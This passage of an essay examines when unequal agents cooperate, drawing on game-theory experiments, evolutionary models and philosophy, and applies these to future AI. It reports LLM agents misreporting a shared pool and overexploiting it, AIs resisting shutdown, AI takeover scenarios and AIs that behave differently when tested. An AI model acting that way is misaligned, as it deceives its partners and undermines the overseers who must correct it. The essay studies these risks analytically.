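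Cooperation is easier when the more productive player is also richer than when both players have equal incomes. The more productive player loses very little by contributing, while the other has less income to withhold and would lose more if cooperation broke down. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest when the more productive player's income is about 2.2 times the other's.

Hauser and colleagues tested these five situations online with 203 pairs of people. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round after that. Pairs in which the more productive player was richer contributed much more than pairs in which the less productive player was richer, and they created the largest surplus. Most of these richer, more productive players contributed the same share of their income as their partners, even though this meant paying three times as much. Richer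 players who were less productive often matched only the amount their partners paid. The theory allows this, because players can sustain matching payments of 25 when δ is at least 0.37.

The benefit therefore depends on who has the money. Most experiments find that unequal incomes on their own reduce cooperation, according to the review *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*. The benefit also depends on the kind of project. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), inequality could raise a group's total payoff when returns grew steadily with contributions, but lowered it when the group had to reach a threshold.

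These results show what happens when a weak player has little to withhold. They don't cover cases where a strong player can use force, because none of these players could take another's income.

### When only one side can leave

Partner choice protects people who can leave for a better partner, so it can harm people when only their partner can leave. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested this with 167 biology students in Germany. One student in each group played a 60-round prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, that student could replace one of the two with a waiting player every ten rounds. Players earned nothing while waiting. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents a round, and mutual defection paid 10 cents.

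The central players earned 20.7 cents per interaction when they couldn't replace their partners and 24.3 cents when they could. Their partners earned 18.8 and 19.4 cents. Cooperation increased over time only in the groups with replacement, and most of the extra money went to the stronger player.

The researchers classified 13 of the 29 central players with this power as extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. Extortioners cooperated 37 percent of the time and their partners 59 percent, but the extortioners still made it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate, as Ann did with Bill. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

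Partners could not easily resist extortion by refusing to cooperate, because they were likely to be replaced. But a small majority of the powerful players did not extort anyone, although they could have earned more by doing so.

A smaller difference in power need not stop cooperation. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired players who could punish severely with players who could punish only weakly. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them brought no further benefit. In a related experiment, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, strong players cooperated less with weak partners than with strong ones, while weak players cooperated more with strong partners. As a result, both players in mixed pairs cooperated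 equally.

### Bosses, kings and a shared pool

In *Bosses and Kings* (2011), Cox, Ostrom and Walker let one player take whatever the others had left. They had 280 people play once in groups of four, according to Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). In one version, the group owned a pool of $120. A player earned $1 for every $3 they took, while every $3 left in the pool paid all four players 75 cents each. Three "peasants" could each take up to $30, and a "king" could then take all that remained.

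Kings took $18.16 on average. In another version with the same payoffs, each player started with private money and chose how much to put into a group fund. The king could take everything in this fund too, but kings took only 63 cents on average. Kings had the same power in both versions, so their behaviour also depended on whose money they thought it was.

Borah repeated the game with eleven large language models. In each group, copies of one model played all four roles for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remained in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. In one version, a "boss" moved last but could take no more than anyone else. In another, a king could take everything, and in a third, the king also told the peasants how much was in the pool and could lie about it. For six of the models, the table shows how many of five runs lasted all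 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by 35 percent with a boss, 73 percent with a king and 87 percent with a king who could lie. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash survived all five runs with an ordinary king, and only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 survived three of five with a king who could lie. Among the six models in the table, kings who could lie misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

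Five runs are too few to measure how reliable a model is. Even if the runs were independent, a model that survives only half the time would survive all five about once in 32 attempts, and Borah tested many models in several versions. The runs may also have been more alike than separate human groups would be, because Borah used settings meant to make each model's answers repeatable. Still, the difference between equal players and kings is too large and too common to be luck. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made almost no difference in the two models on which Borah tried it.

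However, the kings who emptied the pool acted against their own interests. If all four players take $15 each, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and each player earns $20 a round, or $240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which was worth about $24 to them, and the pool then collapsed. When Borah separately asked the six models which plan paid more, all of them chose the sustainable one at least 92 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that many LLM agents misuse power even when restraint pays, but it doesn't show how they would behave if restraint didn't pay.

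In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 kept going to the end, the kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. A purely selfish player who knew which round was last would do the same.

### Avoiding a bully

If weaker agents can keep away from a bully, they may not need to defeat him. Foley and colleagues simulated 20 agents who compete over a resource and can either be aggressive or give way. When one agent is aggressive and the other gives way, the aggressive agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If both fight, the lower-ranked agent gets nothing and the higher-ranked agent gets f, which measures how much rank helps in a fight.

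When ranks make little difference, the agents settle on a convention that prevents fights. For example, visitors may always be aggressive while hosts always give way. When agents meet at random, the top-ranked agent abandons the convention once f exceeds 0.4, because it then gets more by fighting than by giving way. When f reaches about 0.7, the convention collapses completely, and the top half of the population is always aggressive while the bottom half always gives way.

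When the agents could learn whom to visit, most of them kept to the convention at every value of f. Bullies never made up more than about a fifth of the population, and the highest-ranked ones had few or no visitors. When rank also depended on past earnings, agents who became powerful turned aggressive, lost their visitors and then lost their power, without the weaker agents having to organise a levelling coalition.

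The model makes bullies fairly harmless. An agent can avoid visiting a bully but cannot turn one away. However, a host who gives way still earns 0.4 from the visit, whereas real victims often end up with less than they had before. The simulation is therefore good evidence that people can isolate a bully who depends on others for income, but poor evidence about one who can pursue them and take their savings.

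Partner choice can also create inequality (*Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*). People look for partners who are rich and productive as well as cooperative, so those with little to offer may be left with each other.

### When the strongest member does most of the work

Sometimes the strong provide for the weak out of self-interest. Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014), in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*, modelled groups that compete for resources. A group's success depends on its members' total effort, but dominant members get a larger share of what the group wins. Effort is a burden, so each member would prefer the others to make it.

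In the model, members whose share of the rewards is too small contribute nothing, and those with large shares contribute most of the effort. In a group of two where the expected benefit is fairly low, a member stops contributing if its share falls below a quarter. In one simulation with groups of eight, the top three members had about 73 percent of the rewards and contributed nearly all the effort. Total effort rose as shares became more unequal.

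The dominant members of a group often had fewer offspring than the lower-ranking free-riders, because their effort reduced their reproduction more than their extra rewards increased it. They still could not gain by doing less, since dominant members of other groups would then have won more. They did not have to be forced to contribute or to care about the others.

This protects weaker members only while the strongest one benefits from something they all share. For example, a leader who drives off an enemy also protects people who stayed at home. If he could keep all the benefits for himself, or if there were no rival groups, he would have no selfish reason to provide for weaker members. The arrangement also gives them no say in what the group does.

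### Would far stronger AIs reciprocate?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that reciprocity between humans and AIs would make sense only while humans had something to offer. In his view, AIs about as capable as people might cooperate with them, but far more capable AIs could cooperate with one another and would gain little by including humans, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

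In the donation game, Hendrycks's argument amounts to a claim that b falls or x rises. If an AI can earn 2 points by using its time and computing power on its own, it no longer gains from a deal with a human that also leaves it with 2. This could happen even if the human is as productive as before.

But an AI that is better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving some tasks to them, as long as their work is worth more than the time and resources spent dealing with them. Ravens are also a poor comparison in one respect, since they cannot negotiate a contract, learn a new trade or agree on a price. Hendrycks's conclusion becomes more convincing if AIs can also take the land, energy and equipment that people use. For trade to remain worthwhile, humans would then have to be worth more to the AIs as partners than those resources would be without them.

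Hendrycks places more hope for safety in giving AIs suitable goals, building something like a conscience into them, and forming coalitions of AIs and human regulators that can restrain a selfish AI. A coalition would give any single AI more to lose by using force, but it would protect humans only if its other members had a reason to include them.

### Could legal rights keep trade worthwhile?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the law could make cooperation last longer. They consider future AIs that are at least as capable as humans, can carry out long-term plans and have goals people do not want. Under current law, such an AI would be its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI would want to prevent that. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best by disabling the other first,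 even though both would prefer peace to conflict.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. The right would also benefit the AI mainly at humans' expense, so it would give the two sides little shared benefit to protect.

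Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a cancer treatment, for example, in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce many small contracts, and both sides would lose all future trade if they fought.

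Suppose an AI would gain 10 points a year if it won a conflict and nothing if it lost. Without rights, it also expects nothing from peace, so even a small chance of winning makes conflict worthwhile. If rights let it earn 2 points a year from trade, it does better to keep the peace unless its chance of winning is above one in five.

By the same calculation, the proposal could fail if the AI becomes strong enough to have an even chance of winning, because trade must then bring it at least 5 points a year to keep the peace. The AI could also use its property to buy the equipment and allies it needs to win. Wealth from trade may grow enormously over time, as Salib and Goldstein expect, but an AI that won a conflict could keep getting richer too, losing only what humans would have added.

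Courts can enforce contracts against companies because no company is stronger than the state. If an AI could defy all courts and their allies, humans would keep their contract rights only as long as it chose to respect them. So Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most plausible while power is still fairly balanced, which is also when Hendrycks expects reciprocity to work. They and Hendrycks differ mainly about what happens later. Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful for much longer than many people expect, but they do not claim the rights they propose would prevent every conflict.

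### Who is left out

Some philosophers use mutual advantage to explain both why people cooperate and what they owe each other. If justice consists of terms that benefit everyone who accepts them, those with nothing to offer and no means of resisting have no claim to it. David Gauthier defended such a theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and accepted that it excluded animals and people born with severe disabilities, much as Hume had excluded his imaginary creatures.

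Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that such a theory only tells the strong how to use their bargaining power sensibly. He thought justice should protect people who lack that power, and he defended impartial rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that people have claims because of what they are and need, whether or not they can contribute. He added that a society partly determines who can contribute. Someone who cannot read may be fully productive on a farm but unemployable in an office, so it would be circular to organise all work around reading and then exclude that person for being unproductive.

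Martha Nussbaum extended the objection to other species in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Theories that imagine a contract between rough equals exclude animals, except as things the contracting parties may care about. She argued that animals have claims of their own because they can live well or badly as the kind of animal they are.

A defender of the evolutionary account can reply that explaining how a value arose is different from justifying it. People may have developed a sense of fairness because it helped them keep useful partners, but that doesn't mean they owe fairness only to useful partners. Our ability to count probably evolved because it was useful too, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is true only when it is useful. This reply answers the charge that the evolutionary account makes exploitation right, but it doesn't help Gauthier, whose theory was about what justice requires.

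Farm animals provide people with great benefits, but this gives the animals no bargaining power, because farmers can take milk and eggs without their agreement. A farmer has a selfish reason to keep a hen healthy enough to lay, but that may fall far short of a good life. Laws against cruelty often go further, because people who care about animals campaigned for them. When one side is this much stronger, its treatment of the weaker side depends largely on its own values or on outsiders who can restrain it.

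### What would settle the question

Experiments could separate the different advantages of being strong. In a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, experimenters could raise x, the payoff the stronger player can get without cooperating, from 0 to 3 in small steps. The stronger player would earn x by working alone in some groups and take it from its partner in others. Experimenters could also vary whether the weaker player can leave. If players care only about their own payoffs, equal exchange should disappear when x reaches 2, and unequal exchange should disappear at about 2⅔ if the stronger player gets x by working alone. If strong players often continued to share equally beyond those points, self-interest could not explain why.

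A useful test for artificial agents would make emptying the pool the king's most profitable choice. Researchers could then see whether models that held back in Borah's game did so because restraint was more profitable. They should also run each version many more times and mix different models in one group, so that a strong agent is not always dealing with copies of itself.

The dispute between Hendrycks on one side and Salib and Goldstein on the other depends on two quantities that nobody can yet measure. The first is how much humans could contribute to far more capable AIs, compared with the value of the resources humans use. The second is how strong an AI could become before no court or coalition could restrain it. Economists could begin to measure the first by tracking how much people still add to work that AI systems can do alone, and how much the supervision and coordination cost. If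 the human contribution were worth less than its cost in most kinds of work, trade would no longer give AIs a reason to keep the peace.

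## Do these conditions produce values or only useful behaviour?

When a stronger agent no longer benefits from cooperating with a weaker one, the weaker agent is safe only if the stronger one values cooperation for its own sake. A merchant with that value, for example, still ships good cloth in the week before he retires. Until that week, he behaves the same way as a merchant who is honest only for profit, so selection can't favour him over the other. It is therefore unclear how repeated play, reputation, mutual gain and equal power could produce the value as well as the behaviour.

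People often act like the merchant who stays honest. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a place they don't plan to visit again. The waiter is not a relative and can't return the favour, and nobody the traveller knows is watching. Some theorists explain such generosity by selection between groups. Others have tried to explain it by repeated play and reputation, and three of their models show how an agent could come to cooperate without an immediate return.

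### Betting on another meeting

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out in 2011 that people rarely know for certain whether they will meet someone again. They can make the mistake of being generous to someone they never see again, which wastes a small gift, or of cheating someone they do see again, which may ruin a long relationship.

Suppose cooperating takes c = 1 point from a player and gives the partner b = 3. A repeated match lasts ten rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. In a repeated match, a player who cooperates gets 20 points on average and one who defects gets only 3, a loss of 17. In a one-off meeting, cooperating loses the player 1 point compared with defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of a repeated match is above one in 18, so even a player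 who is 90 percent sure that the meeting is a one-off should cooperate. If only half of partners are willing to cooperate, the chance has to be above one in nine.

Delton and colleagues simulated pairs of agents, some of which met once and some repeatedly. Each agent received an unreliable cue about whether it would meet its partner again. Over many generations, the agents came to cooperate often, even when they had correctly concluded that a meeting was probably a one-off.

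These agents still cooperate because they benefit on average, and one that was certain of never meeting its partner again would gain by defecting. However, experimenters routinely tell people that they will play only once, and many cooperate anyway. *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which is that early humans lived in small groups and mostly dealt with people they would see again, so the slightest hint of a future meeting still makes us treat a stranger as a long-term partner. On this view, the generosity is left over from conditions that no longer hold. The paper disputes that repeated play alone could have produced this generosity, because cooperation in its models became reliable only when groups also competed.

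### Cooperating without checking the cost

Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak published a model in 2015 in which agents benefit from choosing not to look at what they could gain. In each round, Bill receives a sealed envelope that states how much he could gain by letting Ann down. He can open it before he decides whether to cooperate. Ann sees whether he opened it and whether he cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

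Suppose each of them gets 1 point when Bill cooperates, and there is a 90 percent chance of another round as long as Ann stays, so the relationship is worth 10 points to Bill. The envelope contains 2 points nine times out of ten and 30 points otherwise. Ann loses 20 points if Bill defects.

If Bill looks and finds 30 points, he gains more by taking them, because the relationship is worth only 10. A partner who looks and defects only when the temptation is this large gives Ann 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 points a round, so she does better to leave anyone who looks. If Bill knows this, he can look once and take whatever is there, but that brings him 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 points on average, compared with the 10 he gets by never looking.

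Bill therefore leaves the envelope shut and cooperates, even in rounds when it contains 30 points. Selection can favour this disposition because Ann can observe how he decides as well as what he does. The two merchants would also have different payoffs if buyers could tell which one checked the profits before every shipment.

People seem to use this signal. In two experiments that Jillian Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and David Rand published in 2016, subjects were more likely to help without first weighing the cost if others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers did prove more trustworthy.

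In the model, Bill benefits from reliably refusing to calculate, but he doesn't have to care about Ann. If he could open the envelope secretly, he would gain by doing so. His restraint also depends on Ann being able to leave, so a partner who can't leave gets nothing from it.

### When thinking is expensive

Adam Bear and David Rand proposed in 2016 that people cooperate in one-off meetings because finding out that a meeting is a one-off takes effort. In their model, a share p of meetings are repeated and the rest are one-off donation games. In a repeated meeting, both players get b − c if they both cooperate and nothing otherwise, since a cheat's brief advantage matters little over a long match.

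A player can respond by intuition, which means responding the same way in every meeting, or can think first and learn which kind of meeting it is. Thinking takes a random number of points, between 0 and 1, from the player's score, and each player has a limit on how much it will give up.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an intuition to cooperate gains 2 points in a repeated meeting with a cooperative partner and loses 1 in a one-off meeting. If p is the probability that a meeting is repeated, this intuition does better than an intuition to defect when 2p is greater than 1 − p. So p must be above one third, which is the familiar threshold c/b.

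A player whose intuition is to cooperate can benefit from thinking only in one-off meetings, where it learns that it can safely defect and save 1 point. These meetings occur with probability 1 − p, so thinking gains the player 1 − p points on average, and the player thinks whenever doing so uses up fewer points than that. It always cooperates in repeated meetings. In one-off meetings, it cooperates when it acts on intuition and defects when it thinks.

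If p is below one third, the intuitive response is to defect, and thinking could help only by revealing a repeated meeting in which to cooperate. But the partner would cooperate only if they had also thought. If everyone else will give up as much as T to think, a partner thinks with probability T, and thinking is worth 2pT. This is less than T, so each player does best to set a lower limit than the others. The limits fall until nobody thinks and everyone defects.

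The table shows the results for different values of p, assuming that the population has reached cooperation wherever cooperation is possible. This assumption is needed because universal defection is also stable at every value of p.

| Share of meetings that are repeated | Intuition | How often players think | Cooperation in one-off meetings | Cooperation in repeated meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
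| 20% | Defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | Cooperate | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 60% | Cooperate | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | Cooperate | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | Cooperate | 10% | 90% | 100% |

People who live mostly among long-term partners therefore cooperate most in the rare meetings where cooperating doesn't benefit them. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* reports that a structured population, in which agents don't mix completely at random, strengthens this tendency. The agents in this model cooperate with strangers because they haven't checked whether they need to. If thinking took no effort, cooperation in one-off meetings would fall to zero in every row, while cooperation in repeated meetings would be unchanged wherever it existed.

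### Do people carry cooperative habits with them?

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested in the laboratory whether such habits form. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), subjects spent about 20 minutes playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For some, the chance of another round was 7/8, so matches lasted eight rounds on average and cooperating could be in a player's interest. For others it was 1/8, so most matches ended after one round. Everyone then played several one-off games with anonymous partners.

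Subjects who had played the long matches were more generous and trusting in the one-off games, and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among those who tended to rely on intuition, as Bear and Rand's model predicts.

Some of the difference could come from expectations. A person who has just met many cooperators may contribute more because they expect the next partner to cooperate too. Expectations can't explain generosity in a dictator game, because the recipient makes no decision. In a 2017 study by Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand, people gave more in a dictator game if they had just played a group game in which a central authority punished free-riders. They were not more willing to punish selfishness themselves, so only some of the habit carried over.

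This is fairly good evidence that people keep cooperating for a while after the incentive has gone. The experiments don't show how long the habit lasts, and a habit that forms in 20 minutes might disappear just as quickly.

### The dispute over intuition

Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak argued in 2012 that people's first impulse is to cooperate because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. They called this the social heuristics hypothesis. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) explains that the hypothesis predicts selfishness will appear only after reflection. People should therefore cooperate more when they have to decide quickly, and they did so in the original experiments.

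Later tests were much less favourable. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found that people told to decide within ten seconds contributed almost the same amount as people told to wait. About two thirds of the first group had missed the deadline. Among people who followed the instructions, the quick group contributed about 10 percentage points more. But people who manage to decide quickly may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is weak evidence of the effect of time pressure.

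Reviews of the evidence also disagree. Rand combined 67 studies in 2016 and found that when people could not gain by cooperating, they cooperated 17 percent more if experimenters encouraged intuition. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, which they could no longer detect after excluding six experiments that had urged people to follow their emotions.

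Some experiments have found the opposite. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure and mental fatigue made people more self-regarding. It also questions whether people can apply an everyday habit to an unfamiliar game without effort, since they must first notice that the situations are alike. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people cooperated less when a second task occupied their attention.

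Supporters can answer that intuition depends on experience. According to *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, people whose partners usually exploit them should defect intuitively. This dependence could explain some of the conflicting results, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers measure people's experience beforehand. People seem to acquire cooperative habits, but the evidence that thinking makes them selfish is much weaker.

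### Millidge's case for recognisable values

Millidge applied similar reasoning to AI in his December 2025 talk, responding to a fear he associated with Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The fear is that if AIs can easily copy themselves, they may compete until every resource goes to survival and growth. Any AI that uses resources to pursue a value would lose to one that doesn't, until no values remain.

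Millidge replied that human values came out of this sort of competition. He argued that natural selection has produced enormous diversity instead of a single best organism, even among plankton that share much the same ocean. Each further improvement in an ability helps less, energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, and a species' success puts selection pressure on others to counter it. He compared this last effect to a coalition forming against someone who is taking over.

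He thinks cooperation spreads for a related reason, which is that a group that works together can beat individuals who fight each other. He explains several human drives as ways of making cooperation work. Affection gives people allies who will help when they are in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist large differences in power. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which each generation teaches to the next.

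On this account, a value such as "thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, but working out the consequences every time would take too much effort, so people learn the rule instead. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* summarises the distinction Millidge has in mind. A direct optimiser searches for the best action whenever it has to act, an amortised one applies a function it has already learned, and people do some of both.

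Millidge's conditions include the usual four, although he groups them differently. He adds that agents must be able to communicate well, that cheating must remain possible, and that nobody can calculate the best move in every case. If many AIs live under these conditions, he expects them to develop values that people might recognise. He also thinks large language models start with an advantage because they have learned abstract human values from human writing.

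### How AIs might break the conditions

Millidge named several ways AIs might fail to meet his conditions. For example, an AI that became much stronger than the rest would have less reason to cooperate, although he noted that coalitions would still matter unless it was stronger than all the others combined.

AIs that would otherwise trade or compete might also merge, combining their goals and acting as one agent. Game theory assumes that agents stay separate, so it's hard to say which of its conclusions would still apply. If AIs stayed separate and each pursued a single goal, such as making paperclips or staplers, they would have fewer chances to trade than people, who want many different things.

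If AIs could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible. Millidge expects such a world to be highly cooperative but to lose many values that exist to prevent cheating, and he thinks this might be a good thing. In Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's model, however, Ann rewards Bill for not calculating only because she can see whether he calculates. AIs that could inspect each other's reasoning might therefore favour partners that don't calculate, as long as they could also leave the ones that do.

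Finally, AIs might be able to calculate everything. Millidge says they could still have something like a civilisation, but with "the endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect" in place of values. They might find that defecting is never the best choice. In Bear and Rand's model, agents likewise rely on calculation when thinking carries no penalty, and they cooperate only when the interaction is repeated.

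### Caring and habit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this account in a reply under the talk's transcript, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*. He objected that Millidge had treated two distinctions as one: whether someone cares about a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else, and whether they follow a habit or work out the best action afresh. A person can have a habit of cooperating and still see cooperation only as a means.

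Byrnes thinks such habits are fragile. As a child, he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, until somebody suggested a better one. Dropping a habit like this takes no great intelligence, since everybody does it constantly. An agent that cooperates from habit might take slightly longer to betray a former ally than one that calculates every move, but Byrnes doesn't regard either as a real friend.

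Byrnes thinks that caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is much more robust. In his view, a capable AI could see the advantages of cooperation by reasoning and would need no feelings of friendship to act on them. Another commenter agreed with him and reversed Millidge's explanation, saying that people cooperate because they feel friendship, rather than developing friendship after finding that cooperation benefits them.

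Both orders could be right about human evolution. Natural selection could have favoured people who cared about their friends, since their friends then helped them. These people would care without calculating the benefit, even though caring spread because it was useful. Millidge and Byrnes disagree more about what competition would do to AIs that can learn and reason much faster than evolution can change their drives. Byrnes's argument applies if training gives an AI only a habit of cooperating. An AI that also gains a lasting concern for others may keep cooperating when it doesn't benefit from it.

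*Being nicer than Clippy* offers a way to define this concern. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so if someone doesn't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. None of the three models is enough to make an agent nice by this standard, because an agent can cooperate because it may meet its partner again, refuse to look in an envelope or save itself the effort of thinking without giving its partner's preferences any weight.

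Other commenters asked whom the AIs would cooperate with. One compared the AIs to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements but which nobody values for their own sake. AIs could likewise trust one another and leave humans out. Apparently in reply, Millidge said that competition produced goodness in human evolution but doesn't always do so. He accepted that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans or lead to values we would think good.

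### Is human kindness an accident?

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks an AI is unlikely to absorb kindness into its core goals, even if it is surrounded by other agents early in its development and rewarded for treating them well. He accepts that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making alliances easier. But an agent can also become a good ally by building a record of honesty or by letting others inspect its reasoning.

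Even an agent that comes to share its partners' goals must settle many details, such as how much weight to give those goals, how long to be patient and how to guard against people who fake friendship. Soares thinks a very different mind would settle them differently, and the result might not look much like kindness to us.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also suggests that human empathy depends on a shortcut. In its account, early humans needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of somebody else's. The imitation wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, which may be why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI that starts without a humanlike brain can't use this shortcut, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike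 itself.

The supplement adds that our ancestors evolved general goodwill before they were clever enough to reason explicitly about allies. Aliens who were better at mathematics when they began to live in groups might instead have tracked exactly how closely they were related. Culture was another accident. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the Christian belief that God made everyone played an important part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every society would have reached the same conclusion without it.

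Soares's last argument is that an AI that starts out with some kindness might lose it when it examines its own goals. It could notice, for example, that it feels kindly only towards people it can see. A human might respond by trying to care about distant people too, but the AI might discard the feeling altogether. Small differences in how minds resolve such conflicts could lead them to act very differently.

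These arguments show that kindness isn't the only way to find allies. They are less convincing as evidence that it is a rare one, since we know of only one species that reflects on its values.

### Could a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, challenged Soares on this point in 2023. He defined kindness narrowly, as respect for the preferences of existing weak agents, and estimated that people would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to it. A powerful AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to leave humans alive and reasonably well off. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would have too little kindness to devote even that much.

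He thought a long list of accidents behind human kindness weakened the case that kindness is rare in other minds. If ten independent features of our history each made us a little kinder, other minds would probably have some features with the same effect. AIs have several that humans lacked, because developers train them to imitate people and reward them for behaving kindly. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

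Christiano also argued that selection would hardly act against such a small amount of kindness. Suppose two kinds of AI grow in proportion to the resources they reinvest, and only one kind uses any of its resources to help people. If it uses 1 percent, its numbers relative to its rival's will halve in about 69 rounds of growth, compared with about 690,000 rounds if it uses a millionth.

An AI with only the Earth's resources might have to give up a large share of them to be kind, because it would leave people their land and energy. That share would become tiny if the AI later spread through space. Christiano accepted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

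Soares replied that "respecting preferences" could mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive the results. It might also prefer to spend the same resources on something that only resembled helping us. He doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more likely to teach it our own idea of friendship than to give it what it wanted.

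A larger interest can also outweigh a small concern for others. People spend money on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and milk. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, and it is weak where the AI has a good use for what humans need.

### Predictions and tests

The four positions predict different things about an AI that has learned to cooperate because it paid.

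| | What makes cooperation last | What happens when cooperation stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Millidge | Rules of thumb that agents use because calculation is expensive | The rules survive unless agents can afford to calculate every case |
| Byrnes | Caring about others for their own sake | Habits soon disappear, but real caring remains |
| Soares | Particular features of human brains and history | The AI probably drops or reinterprets whatever resembled kindness |
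| Christiano | Any of several routes, including training on human behaviour | A small concern may survive where it costs little |

Experimenters could test the claims about habit by repeating *Habits of Virtue* and then keeping people playing one-off games for hours or days, while showing some of them exactly how much they lose by cooperating. If Byrnes is right about learned habits, cooperation should fall quickly, especially among those who see their losses. Any generosity that remained would be better evidence of a value, or of an older habit from outside the laboratory.

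Researchers could train a population of AIs in a setting where cooperating benefits each agent, then remove one condition at a time. They could also vary how long the agents can reason before acting. If cooperation fell as reasoning time increased, that would support Millidge's view that values are substitutes for calculation. To test Christiano's argument, they could compare agents that learned from human text with agents that learned only by playing. Some LLM agents defect in one-shot games, but this doesn't settle the question because it doesn't show why the others cooperate.

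Behaviour alone may also mislead, because an AI that suspects a test has a reason to keep cooperating. Researchers would need to examine how it reaches its decisions, for instance by checking whether it works out its own payoff first. Even then, an AI might change its goals after it became more capable, as Soares expects. Researchers can't safely test whether it would still cooperate if it no longer needed people, because they would have to give it the power to do without them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a more cautious approach, in which people influence both what AIs want and what options they have, and use the AIs' work to make the next generation safer.

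## Do artificial agents cooperate under the same conditions?

People wrote every strategy in Axelrod's tournaments. Researchers have since let programs find their own strategies, first by trial and error and more recently with large language models, whose training text includes a lot about cooperation and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Two reinforcement learning programs usually end up defecting against each other if each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Early in training both move nearly at random, so with the usual payoffs cooperation earns 1.5 points on average and defection earns 3. Both therefore learn to defect, and from then on a program that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1.

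In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues designed programs that estimated how their own behaviour would affect what their partner learned next. When a program returned cooperation, its partner learned that cooperating brings more points. Two such programs learned to play something like tit-for-tat and mostly cooperated, while ordinary learners mostly defected.

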